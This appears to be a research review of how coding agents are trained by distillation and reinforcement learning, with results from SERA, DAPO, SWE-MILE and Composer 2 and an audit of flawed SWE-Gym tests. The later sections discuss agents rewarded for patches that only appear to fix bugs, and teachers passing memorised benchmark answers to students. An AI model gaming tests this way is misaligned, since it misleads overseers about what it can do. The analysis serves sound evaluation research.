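SERA selects trajectories without using tests. Shen and colleagues pick a random function in a working project and tell the teacher that the function has a certain type of problem, chosen from a list of 51. The prompt is deliberately vague, so the teacher may fix a bug, reorganise code or improve documentation. The teacher then describes its change in the style of a pull request. In a second run, the teacher gets only this description and tries to make the same change.

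The check, which the team calls soft verification, compares the two patches line by line:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

P₁ and P₂ are the sets of changed lines in the first and second patches. If the first patch changes ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, r is 0.6. This comparison works on any repository, even one with poor or no tests.

Shen and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between students trained on trajectories with different minimum values of r, up to a complete match. They therefore trained their main models on second runs without requiring any overlap. The best of these models, SERA-32B, started from Qwen3-32B, which scores 24.4% on SWE-bench Verified. After training on about 25,000 trajectories from GLM-4.6, a much larger open model, it scored 49.5% with a context of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000. GLM-4.6 scores 60.8% with the 32,000-token context.

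The method is also cheap. Shen and colleagues estimate that SERA can match DeepSWE, an open model trained with RL that scores 42.2%, for about $2,000 of computing, including data generation. They also estimate that it can match SkyRL-Agent, another RL-trained model, at 1/26 of the cost, and SWE-smith at 1/57. The comparison with SWE-smith somewhat overstates SERA's advantage, because SWE-smith's data works much better on the older Qwen 2.5 (32.6%) than on the Qwen 3 model that SERA uses (about 25%). With the same base model, teacher and number of trajectories, SERA scored 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%.

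### How much failed runs hurt

Slinko and colleagues tested the filter more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-smith trajectories and ran each evaluation on SWE-bench Verified seven times.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 27.7% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| Both | 28.5% |
| Both, with harmful steps in the failed runs masked | 32.2% |

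Discarding failed runs raised the score by 2.4 points, but training on failed runs alone still produced most of the improvement over the untrained model. A failed run can contain many sensible steps, such as finding the right file and reproducing the bug. For the last row, Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each step in the failed runs, and training excluded the steps labelled harmful from the loss. This gave the best score, even though Claude caught only 28% of the harmful steps in a sample that people had labelled by hand.

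These results are compatible with SERA's. SERA's experiment averaged only three evaluation runs per condition, and the scores for different levels of verification varied by up to 2.9 points, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size that Slinko and colleagues found. Shen and colleagues suggest that students first learn general skills, such as navigating a project, and that the final patch doesn't have to be right for them to do so. Correct examples may matter more once the student has those skills.

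Other teams have also found uses for imperfect runs. Tao and colleagues gained 1.2 points by adding about 4,000 runs that found the right files but didn't fix the bug. Masking the agent's malformed commands and similar errors, even in successful runs, gained about two more points. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) first trained a 32B student on 300,000 trajectories in which the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, could read and edit code but not run it. They then trained it on 13,000 ordinary trajectories, including failures. The student reached 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.6% for the teacher.

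Filtering by test results also doesn't separate good steps from bad ones within a run, or efficient runs from inefficient ones. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) selects for both step quality and efficiency. It reports that training on only 1,800 SWE-Gym trajectories chosen this way gave scores up to 10.8 points higher than ordinary filtering, and runs that cost about 15% less.

### What this stage gives the student

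Much of the early gain comes from learning the basics of operating as an agent. In the SWE-Gym experiments, the 7B model got stuck repeating the same action on 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before training and 21.0% after. The 14B model submitted an empty patch 44.9% of the time before and 14.5% after.

Tao and colleagues tracked how an 8B student's failures changed during training. At first, the most common problem was that the student didn't reproduce the bug (39% of failures). This disappeared after one pass through the data, and running out of turns became the main problem (35%). In later passes, most of the remaining failures came from editing the wrong place or writing the wrong fix. The student had learned the routine of exploring, reproducing, editing and submitting before it became good at repairing bugs.

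The teacher's written reasoning is an important part of the data. When Shen and colleagues removed it from 4,200 trajectories and left only the tool calls, the student's score fell from 41% to 23%.

These skills also make RL practical, because RL needs occasional successes to learn from. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each task and all tasks are equally hard. The 7B model succeeds on 1.8% of attempts before fine-tuning, so it would solve only about 14% of tasks at least once. After fine-tuning, it succeeds on 10.6% of attempts and would solve about 59% of tasks at least once. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true figures would be lower, but the difference would still be large.

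### Limits of imitation

Students also copy habits that have nothing to do with skill. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) describes a student that stopped calling tools after it was trained on successful runs by OpenAI's o3-mini. The teacher often put its reasoning in one turn and its tool call in the next, and the student learned to produce only the reasoning. Joining the two turns in the training data solved the problem. Similarly, when SERA's model runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it tries to finish by calling a `submit` tool that its training scaffold had but Claude Code lacks.

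Imitation can even make a capable student worse. The student trains only on situations the teacher got into, but when it works alone it must deal with the results of its own choices. *SWE-OPD* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on unfiltered runs by a larger Qwen model, and the smaller model's performance fell. The paper suggests that copying the teacher's runs distorted what the student had already learned, though it didn't test whether filtering out failed runs would have helped. The same effect may explain why most of the public datasets in RepoFactory's comparison lowered the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was already a strong agent.

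The gains from more data shrink as the dataset grows. In SERA's scaling experiment, with the smaller GLM-4.5-Air as teacher, the first 400 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B from 24.4% to 33.5%. It reached 39.7% with 3,000 and 46.6% with 16,000. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to these results that levels off at about 70%, but that level is far beyond the data and above the teacher's score. They expect students to exceed their teachers only slightly, so developers at the frontier, who have no stronger model to copy, would need RL to go further.

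Rejection sampling also favours easy tasks, because those are the ones the teacher solves. Pan and colleagues had a 7B model attempt 230 tasks 30 times each, and its 172 successes covered only 36 tasks. When they kept at most two successes per task, training on the remaining 62 trajectories gave a score of 9.7% on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 9.3% for all 172. The difference is only about one task, but the smaller set took much less training.

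In SWE-Lego, filtering for successful trajectories shifted the data away from real bugs. Tasks from real pull requests, with gold patches averaging 138 lines, made up 57% of the tasks but only 36% of the fully successful trajectories. The rest came from inserted bugs, whose fixes averaged 19 lines. Capping the number of successes per task can't correct this, because it adds no examples of tasks the teacher never solves.

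### Whether teachers pass on benchmark answers

A teacher model may have memorised the fixes to benchmark tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) cites Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, which describe screening three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation and leaving the flagged tasks out of the headline scores. If training tasks overlap with a benchmark, a teacher that has memorised a fix can write it out. The fix passes the tests, so the filter keeps the run, and the student trains on the answer token by token. Rejection sampling would favour these tasks, because the teacher solves them more reliably.

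SWE-Gym and SWE-Next avoid this direct route to contamination by excluding SWE-bench's repositories. Part of the SERA work uses one of them, Django, to show that a student model can specialise in one project. Shen and colleagues generated trajectories from Django at five points across the period that the benchmark's Django tasks cover. The later snapshots should already include the fixes for many of the earlier tasks, and the teacher could read that code, although the paper states that the data contains no solutions to benchmark tasks. The specialised student scored 52.2% on the Django tasks, about the same as its teacher's 51.2%, and some of that score may come from exposure to the fixes. The main SERA models use other repositories, but the teacher saw a sample from SWE-bench Verified as a style guide each time it wrote a task description.

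A teacher model may also pass on knowledge of a benchmark through trajectories unrelated to it, though the evidence comes from other kinds of models. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a teacher on the test questions of GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, then used it to train a tiny student on a separate set of medical questions. The student scored 73.9% on GPQA, while the same model without the contaminated teacher scored 25.8%, close to chance. However, this student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer, which carry far more information than a written trajectory. *Training on the Test Model* (2024) also found that contaminated teachers can inflate the scores of student models that rank search results.

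A later study used ordinary text, which is closer to how coding agents learn. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) again trained a teacher on GPQA questions, then had it answer unrelated everyday prompts. A small Qwen student trained on those answers rose from 26.3% to 31.3% on GPQA, while a student of an uncontaminated teacher didn't improve. When the teachers produced only sequences of numbers, students scored 29.8% with the contaminated teacher and 28.3% with the clean one. The test has 198 questions, so the gap between teachers was ten questions with everyday prompts, which is suggestive, and three with number sequences, which could easily be chance.

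The effect might be weaker for coding agents because a benchmark fix is many tokens long, whereas a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. Earlier work also found that hidden traits passed through number sequences only when teacher and student shared a base model, and many coding students have a teacher from a different model family, such as GLM for SERA. However, agent trajectories are much longer than answers to everyday prompts and are full of code, so they could carry more of the teacher's information about a project.

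No published study appears to have measured whether coding agents pass benchmark answers to students through trajectories from unrelated repositories. A direct test would start with two copies of the same teacher and train one on benchmark fixes. It would then train a separate student on each copy's trajectories from unrelated repositories. If the student of the benchmark-trained teacher did better than the other student on those benchmark tasks but not on similar new ones, the teacher would have passed on its answers.

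## Reinforcement learning with test results as the reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no stronger model to copy, and it gives the agent practice with the situations its own choices lead to.

### The training loop

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, by repeating these steps:

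1. Select a batch of tasks (300 at first, 100 later in training).
2. Have the current model attempt each task ten times, with a separate container for each attempt.
3. Run the hidden tests on each final patch. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for long runs.
4. Compare the ten rewards for each task to see which attempts did better than the rest.
5. Adjust the model's weights so that the tokens in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

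The updated model then makes ten new attempts per task, so a batch of 300 tasks requires 3,000 new runs. As in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), only the agent's own tokens count toward the training loss.

### GRPO

Training needs a measure of whether an attempt went better than expected. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids this expense by comparing each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. In a group of G attempts, the advantage of attempt i is

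A_i = (R_i − R̄) / (σ + δ)

where R_i is the attempt's reward, R̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. A rare success has more influence than a common one. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven pass, each gets +0.38. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

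Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. In slightly simplified notation, GRPO then changes the weights θ to increase

J(θ) = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|τ_i|) Σ_j min( ρ_ij A_i, clip(ρ_ij, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

The sums run over each attempt i and each token j that the agent wrote in it, and |τ_i| is the number of those tokens. The ratio ρ_ij is the probability the model now gives token j, divided by the probability it gave that token when writing it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

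Clipping limits how much the model changes in response to one batch. Without it, a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the model drastically. For example, suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10. If the token belongs to a successful attempt, raising its probability increases J only until it reaches 0.12, and if it belongs to a failed attempt, lowering its probability increases J only until it reaches 0.08.

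### What DAPO changes

Golubev and colleagues used DAPO, an extension of GRPO that makes four changes.

DAPO raises the limit on how much a token's probability can increase per batch and leaves the limit on decreases unchanged. Under the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can only rise to 0.012, which makes it hard for the model to adopt unusual actions that work. The same limit barely constrains a token already at 0.9, since its probability can't rise above 1. Raising the limit helps prevent entropy collapse, in which the model's attempts become so similar that it stops exploring. Golubev and colleagues allowed an increase of 30% at first and 26% later.

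**Dynamic sampling.** DAPO drops attempts with zero advantage, so that they don't take up space in the training batch.

GRPO averages the loss within each attempt first, so a token in an attempt of 100,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as one in an attempt of 10,000. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the batch, so every token counts equally and long attempts have more influence than under GRPO.

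DAPO penalizes long responses by subtracting from the reward an amount that grows with the response's length. Golubev and colleagues base the penalty on the agent's steps instead of its tokens. In their first stage, the penalty starts after 10 steps and rises linearly to 1 at the 40-step limit, so a successful run earns 0.5 if it takes 25 steps and nothing if it takes 40.

More recent projects have also removed parts of GRPO. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes an agent trained only with RL, does not divide advantages by the standard deviation or the loss by the length of each attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026), by Song, Huang and colleagues, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial model, leave out the same two steps. Dividing by the standard deviation can make a trivial difference in reward count as much as a large one. If four attempts get a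 reward of 1.00 and four get 0.99 because they were slightly longer, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had passed and four had failed.

The formula in Golubev and colleagues' paper also has this problem. When all ten attempts at a task fail, the length penalty still gives the longer ones a lower reward, so training pushes the model toward shorter failures.

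### Choosing tasks that teach something

A task helps training only if the agent solves it on some attempts but not others, and most tasks don't meet this requirement. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B attempt each candidate task four times. In a random sample of 951 tasks, the model failed all four attempts on 72.7% and succeeded on all four on 13.4%, so it solved only about one task in seven some of the time.

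They trained a similar model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, separately on that random sample and on 951 tasks that Qwen3.6-27B had solved one to three times out of four. The model's score on validation tasks rose to an average of 67.1% with the screened tasks, but its final score with the random sample was the same as its starting score.

The most useful training tasks also change as the agent improves. In Du and colleagues' main run with the OpenHands scaffold, 44.7% of the groups gave no learning signal during the first pass through the screened data. This rose to 51.4% by the last pass because the agent now solved more of the tasks on every attempt. Before their second stage, Golubev and colleagues addressed this by removing the easiest tasks and those the agent had never solved, which cut the training set from 7,249 tasks to 2,028.

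This requirement also affects which public datasets work for RL. Together AI tried SWE-smith and SWE-Gym but saw little improvement, often because every attempt at a task failed. It had more success with R2E-Gym, whose easier tasks gave the agent something to learn from at the start.

### Runs that reach the limit

Repository tasks take dozens of steps, and every file the agent reads uses up part of its context. Many runs therefore end when they reach a limit on tokens, steps or time. Developers disagree about how to treat these runs.

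Together AI excludes these runs from training because an agent can write the right patch by chance, fail to identify it as correct, and then edit unrelated files. Rewarding the run would reinforce that behaviour. In the company's tests with a 14-billion-parameter model, excluding these runs prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

Golubev and colleagues warn against this. In their experiments, runs that filled the context were often stuck in a loop, and an agent that is never penalized for looping may loop more often.

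When Song and colleagues tried Together AI's method, the reward kept falling until training collapsed. About 20% of their early runs hit a limit, and in 24.3% of those the agent had already fixed the bug but kept writing and rerunning tests instead of submitting. Song and colleagues therefore submit the code as it stands when time runs out and give half the normal reward if it passes. They also tell the agent after every step how many steps it has left. With these changes, the reward rose steadily.

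They suggest that the results differ because Together AI's agent started without SFT and trained on easier tasks, while theirs had already learned to work in long runs. In small experiments, Cursor found no benefit from excluding overlong runs and kept them. On balance, the evidence favours keeping these runs, at least for agents that have been through SFT.

Infrastructure failures provide no information about the agent's choices. Song and colleagues exclude runs whose container failed to start. Du and colleagues exclude setup failures and timeouts, which made up 2.4% to 7.1% of runs, depending on the scaffold.

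### Slow runs and outdated data

Each training step in DeepSWE needed 512 containers at once, for eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. Running several experiments in parallel took thousands of containers and crashed Docker, so Together AI switched to a system that spreads them over many machines. The company also ran only a selection of each task's tests. It stopped them after 5 minutes, compared with 30 minutes in the official SWE-bench evaluation, so a correct patch with slow tests could receive no reward.

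On average, though, the agent's own work takes up far more time than the containers. In Du and colleagues' OpenHands runs, an attempt took about 15 minutes, and the agent's work accounted for 91% of that. Setting up the container took 22 seconds on average and running the tests took 36, but one test run in a hundred took more than 15 minutes.

These slow cases matter because in synchronous RL, the simplest form, training waits until every attempt in the batch has finished. When Du and colleagues ran attempts in synchronous batches to screen tasks, the typical stall at the end of a batch lasted 39 minutes. In asynchronous training, new attempts start as soon as old ones finish, even while the weights are updating. Over 7.5 hours, this allowed seven updates instead of three. The asynchronous run also had faster hardware for its updates. After correcting for this, Du and colleagues estimate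 that an update took 1.0 hours instead of 1.9.

The drawback is that an attempt may come from an older version of the model than the one being trained on it. The ratio ρ in the objective partly corrects for this, but it becomes less reliable as the versions differ more. Du and colleagues allow the data to be at most one version behind. Cursor sends new weights to the machines during a run, so the later part of a long attempt comes from a newer model.

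The correction also depends on knowing the exact probability with which the model chose each token. Golubev and colleagues discovered this when they upgraded the software that generates the attempts, and the new version silently excluded unlikely tokens. Scores improved at first, then fell after 5 to 10 rounds of training, because the attempts no longer came from the distribution that the formula assumed. Performance recovered once they turned the filter off.

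A similar mismatch can occur in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Tiny numerical differences can make the training software select different weights from those used to generate the token. Cursor records the original selection and reuses it during training, as do Du and colleagues.

### Giving credit to individual steps

Because GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, the sensible steps in a failed run get the same penalty as the mistake, and unnecessary steps in a successful run get the same reward as the fix. These errors should average out over enough attempts, but each attempt takes a lot of time and compute.

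*SWE-MILE* adds a small reward for visible progress. It gives each state of a run a score called a potential:

Φ = 0.05 × N + 0.2 × V

N is the share of the relevant files that the agent has seen, and these can be the files that the gold patch edits. A file counts as 0.2 if its path appears in search results and 1 if the agent reads its contents. V measures the tests:

V = p − 0.1 × [b > 0] − 0.5 × b

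Here p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass and b is the share of pass-to-pass tests that the agent has broken. The term in square brackets is 1 if the agent has broken any and 0 otherwise. Each step earns the change in Φ that it causes. In this invented example, the task has one relevant file, two fail-to-pass tests and 50 pass-to-pass tests:

| Step | N | V | Φ | Reward for the step |
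|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Reads the right file | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Fixes one failing test but breaks five others | 1 | 0.35 | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| Fixes the other test and repairs the five | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.13 |

An agent can't increase its reward by rereading a file or by breaking a test and then repairing it, because the gains and losses cancel out. Each step also receives part of the reward for later progress, starting with 18% of the next step's reward. SWE-MILE adds these step rewards to an advantage based on the final test result, which remains the larger signal.

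The method has to run the hidden tests after every edit. To save time, it repeats each edit in a second container and runs the tests there while the agent carries on. This adds about two seconds to a run.

Training used 1,952 Python tasks from SWE-rebench V2, the mined dataset from Nebius. The table gives the average of four runs on each benchmark.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Steps | SWE-Bench Pro | Steps |
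|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 80 | 30.8% | 86 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 114 | 33.9% | 112 |
| SWE-MILE without progress rewards | 59.4% | 116 | 34.7% | 116 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 82 | 39.3% | 78 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, since they differ only in the progress rewards. These rewards added more than four points on each benchmark and reduced the agent's steps by about 30%. Most of the benefit came from the test term: the score on Verified was 62.0% without the file term and 60.7% without the test term. A weakness of the file term is that a good fix may be in a different file from the one the developers edited.

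*DeRL-SWE* instead divides the work into the fixed steps of the Agentless scaffold, in which the model first locates the fault and then repairs it. In the first stage of training, the model is given the correct location and learns only to make the repair. In the second, it learns both steps, and the reward for choosing a location depends on how well the repairs that start from it turn out. If three of four repairs from one location pass and none of the four from another do, the model learns to prefer the first location, even though one repair from it failed.

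The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scores 47.4% on SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 61.8% when it generates several patches and selects one. These scores aren't comparable with SWE-MILE's because the scaffolds are so different. The method also relies on dividing the task into two steps, but an agent that moves freely between reading, editing and testing has no single point at which it chooses a location.

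### What SFT and RL each add

How much RL contributes depends largely on the model's earlier training. Golubev and colleagues began with a model that often wrote commands in the wrong format. They had it attempt each of their 7,249 tasks ten times and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 successful attempts, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%. The first stage of RL raised the score to 35.7%, and the second, with twice the context and twice as many steps, raised it to 39.0%.

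The benefit of the second stage is less certain than that of the first. The final model also had twice as much context during evaluation, which may account for some of the gain. On two sets of newer tasks from SWE-rebench, the first stage raised scores from 22.5% to 36.5% and from 21.0% to 31.2%. After the second stage, the scores were 35.0% and 31.7%, not clearly different.

DeepSWE skipped SFT. Together AI trained Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it acts, on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks. Training ran for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 100,000 attempts in total, and took six days on 64 GPUs. The model's score rose from 23% to 42.2%.

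Most of the improvement in SWE-Master came from SFT. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on successful runs by two much stronger models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, which raised its score from 6.2% to 57.8%. RL added another 3.6 points. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.8 points from RL, reaching 33.4%. But the gains from more SFT data had already begun to level off, so RL may have produced improvements that more SFT would not have.

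The evidence on whether to begin with SFT is mixed. Together AI tried RL on four versions of Qwen3-32B that it had fine-tuned on runs by Claude models, and none improved after 100 steps. But in *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that starting with SFT made RL work better for an agent that writes tests. Given an issue, the agent has to write a test that fails on the old code and passes with the gold patch. Before this training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did this on 22.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. When they applied RL without SFT, the reward stayed low and erratic because many attempts weren't valid submissions. SFT on 5,000 runs raised the success rate to 39.6%, and RL then raised it to 62.2%. Doubling the SFT runs to 10,000 made no difference.

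The choice of teacher also mattered. The successful SFT runs came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and included its reasoning. When the runs came instead from GPT-5.6, a stronger model, and lacked its reasoning, the agent did almost as well after SFT (35.4%) but barely improved with RL (36.2%). Missing reasoning can't fully explain Together AI's failures, however, because some of its SFT data contained reasoning.

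Tao, Peng and colleagues also trained a second agent to repair the code. The original model already solved 61.2% of the benchmark tasks, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. RL raised its score to 68.3%. Adding feedback from the trained test writer raised it to 72.6%, though this required extra computing for each task. Using tests from the untrained writer instead lowered the score to 64.6%.

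The table compares scores on SWE-bench Verified at each stage.

| Work | Model | At the start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | 11.4% | 20.5% | 39.0% |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 23% | – | 42.2% |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6.2% | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| Tao, Peng and colleagues (repair) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2% | – | 68.3% |
| Du and colleagues, OpenHands | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64.0% | – | 70.4% |
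| Du and colleagues, Claude Code | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 62.4% | – | 68.2% |
| Du and colleagues, OpenCode | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 57.2% | – | 66.6% |

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the results are still useful as evidence about method, because those models started with so little skill that the effect of each stage is easy to see. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, outscores both of the 2025 agents by at least 15 points before any further training. Its developers had presumably already trained it to work as an agent. SWE-MILE lists a score of 96.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although exposure to the benchmark may have raised the scores of newer models.

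SFT and RL also change behaviour in different ways. In SWE-Master, SFT reduced the average run from about 115 steps to 94, as the model picked up its teachers' more direct approach. RL increased it again to 111, with more editing and testing. Du and colleagues saw a similar change with OpenHands, where the average run grew from 47 steps to 83. The agent read twice as many files before its first edit, and the share of runs in which it reread a file after changing it rose from 74% to 98%. It improved much less at recovering from errors. The success rate among runs in which a command failed rose from 63.9% to 66.8%.

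So SFT can teach a weak model how to operate as an agent, and RL then makes it more thorough, which uses more compute per run. SWE-MILE's results suggest that the added compute is partly a side effect of rewarding only the final outcome, since its agent scored higher than the GRPO agent in far fewer steps.

### Composer 2

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and it trained Composer 2 for that product. Training started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

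The first phase was continued pretraining on a large dataset consisting mostly of code, followed by a short round of SFT. To check whether continued pretraining helps with RL, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, then trained each version with the same SFT and RL. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in RL.

The second phase was RL inside Cursor's own scaffold. The agent had the same tools as in the product, including a copy of the company's search service, and worked on tasks chosen to resemble user requests. It trained on each task only once.

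The reward also covered more than correctness. Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and not finishing it. It introduced some of these during training, after the model began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments or to use only the command line. Another penalty discourages unnecessary work:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

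where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the agent has used, and k and q control the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, the next 5 cost another 2, and the next 7 another 2. Extra effort therefore costs most on easy tasks, where the user expects a quick answer, and the agent can still afford to work for a long time on hard ones.

When a task exceeds the context limit, the model writes a summary and continues from there. The final reward applies to the summaries as well, so the model learns which details it will need later.

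The table shows the results in Cursor's scaffold. CursorBench is the company's private benchmark, and Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of work on the command line.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Part of this improvement comes from learning to use the scaffold. Kimi's developers report 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual in their own setup, almost the same as Composer 2's score. On Terminal-Bench they report 50.8%, so most of Composer 2's gain remains in that comparison. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with KAT-Coder, another model trained with both SFT and RL. It beat its base model by 3.4 points in Claude Code but was 0.4 points worse in OpenHands. This hardly matters for Cursor, since its customers use its scaffold, but an RL gain measured in one scaffold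 may not carry over to another. Cursor also doesn't report how much of Composer 2's improvement came from pretraining and how much from RL.

### Does pass@k rise too?

RL could raise pass@1 just by making an agent more consistent at tasks it already solves occasionally. In that case, pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts, would hardly change. Several studies of language models have argued that RL mostly works this way.

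For coding agents, both measures usually rise. Golubev and colleagues report these scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After SFT | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After the first RL stage | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After the second RL stage | 39.0% | 58.4% |

The final model solves more tasks in one attempt than the original did in ten. Cursor also found that, on tasks it had kept out of training, the average score and the best score from several attempts both rose throughout RL.

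SWE-Master suggests the opposite. RL raised the agent's single-attempt score by 3.6 points. But when another model picked the most promising of eight attempts, the agent scored 70.8% with RL and 70.2% without it. These scores can understate pass@8, because the other model sometimes picks a wrong patch when a correct one is available. Still, the small difference suggests that after such extensive SFT, RL mainly made the agent more reliable.

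A rise in pass@10 doesn't prove that an agent has gained new abilities. An agent that solves a task in 2% of attempts can already solve it, but if training raises that rate to 20%, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts goes from 18% to 89%. To find out whether the abilities are new, researchers would have to give the original model hundreds of attempts at each task and check whether it ever solves the ones that the trained model can.

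## Tests that reward the wrong patches

GRPO makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever passed the tests, so when the tests are wrong, the agent learns the wrong thing. Before training on a task, developers usually check only that the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. This shows that at least one patch can earn the reward. But the check covers only two versions of the code, and during training an agent may submit dozens of others. Some will fix the bug differently from the gold patch, and some will only appear to fix it.

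The tests usually come from the same pull request as the fix. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE* that the test writer already had the fix and mainly wanted to stop the bug from coming back. That person had no reason to allow for other solutions or to look for wrong ones.

Two tasks from SWE-Gym show how tests can give the wrong result. In a task for the data tool DVC, a hidden test uses a private method and a private flag that the issue never mentions, so it rejects correct fixes that lack them (a false negative). In a task for the data library pandas, a model's patch passes every test but ignores an option called `into` (a false positive).

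### An audit of SWE-Gym

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how common both errors are in SWE-Gym. They used two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and looked for false negatives in four steps:

1. Both models examine every assertion, or individual check, in the fail-to-pass tests. They see the issue, the relevant code and the gold patch, but not how often agents solve the task.
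2. If either model suspects that an assertion could reject a correct patch, each model writes a "witness", a patch that does what the issue asks but differs from the gold patch in the suspect detail.
3. The tests run on the witness. The task counts as flawed if they reject it and the model that wrote it considers it a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. Where the two models disagree or are unsure, each reviews the other's witness and they debate. This happened for most of the 374 tasks that reached this step, and it cleared 171 of them.

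The models judged the assertions of 2,001 tasks and found that 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects some correct fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. About half the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

Running the witness patch proves that the tests reject it, but whether it is a correct fix is a matter of opinion. One issue for MONAI, a medical imaging library, describes a function that mishandles "a numpy array with 0 dims". The hidden test also uses the plain number 5 as input. One model interpreted the issue as covering only arrays. The other classified a fix that leaves numbers broken as incomplete, because the issue names the underlying cause and illustrates it with a plain number.

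Two members of the team therefore checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed that for 33 of 45 suspect assertions, the issue and repository did not determine the required detail. Among 30 assertions from tasks that had passed the audit, one member found this problem in three and the other found it in one. The 55% figure may be somewhat too high, but the models were clearly finding real problems.

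Flawed tests are more common in tasks that agents fail. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a flawed test that the team couldn't repair, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human annotators' labels from another project show a similar contrast (61% against 21%). When the team gave the model 16 more attempts and a larger budget, 79% of the tasks it still couldn't solve were flawed, compared with 34% of those it now solved.

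So a task that an agent never solves is more likely to be broken than hard, at least in SWE-Gym and for a model of this size. If a training plan saves the "hardest" tasks for when the agent is stronger, many of them will still be impossible then, unless the agent guesses or remembers what the tests require.

To measure false positives, the team collected 1,854 distinct patches that had passed the tests of audited tasks. A patch counted as wrong only if both models labeled it incorrect and a script confirmed this. The script had to give the same output on the old code and on the gold patch, but a different output on the patch being checked, which shows that the patch broke something that used to work. By this standard, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. False positives were common at every difficulty level.

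Another 37.3% were undetermined, including 172 patches that both models labeled incorrect without a script to prove it. The method also can't detect a patch that only half fixes the bug but breaks nothing. But when the two team members checked 15 of the supposed false positives, one found 10 incorrect and the other found 12. The true rate could be well above or somewhat below a quarter.

### What the errors teach the agent

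The task pandas-53409 shows how a false negative affects training. The issue proposes phasing out raw JSON text as input to `read_json` but doesn't specify the wording of the warning to users. The hidden test requires the exact two sentences that the pandas developers chose, including the advice to "wrap it in a 'StringIO' object".

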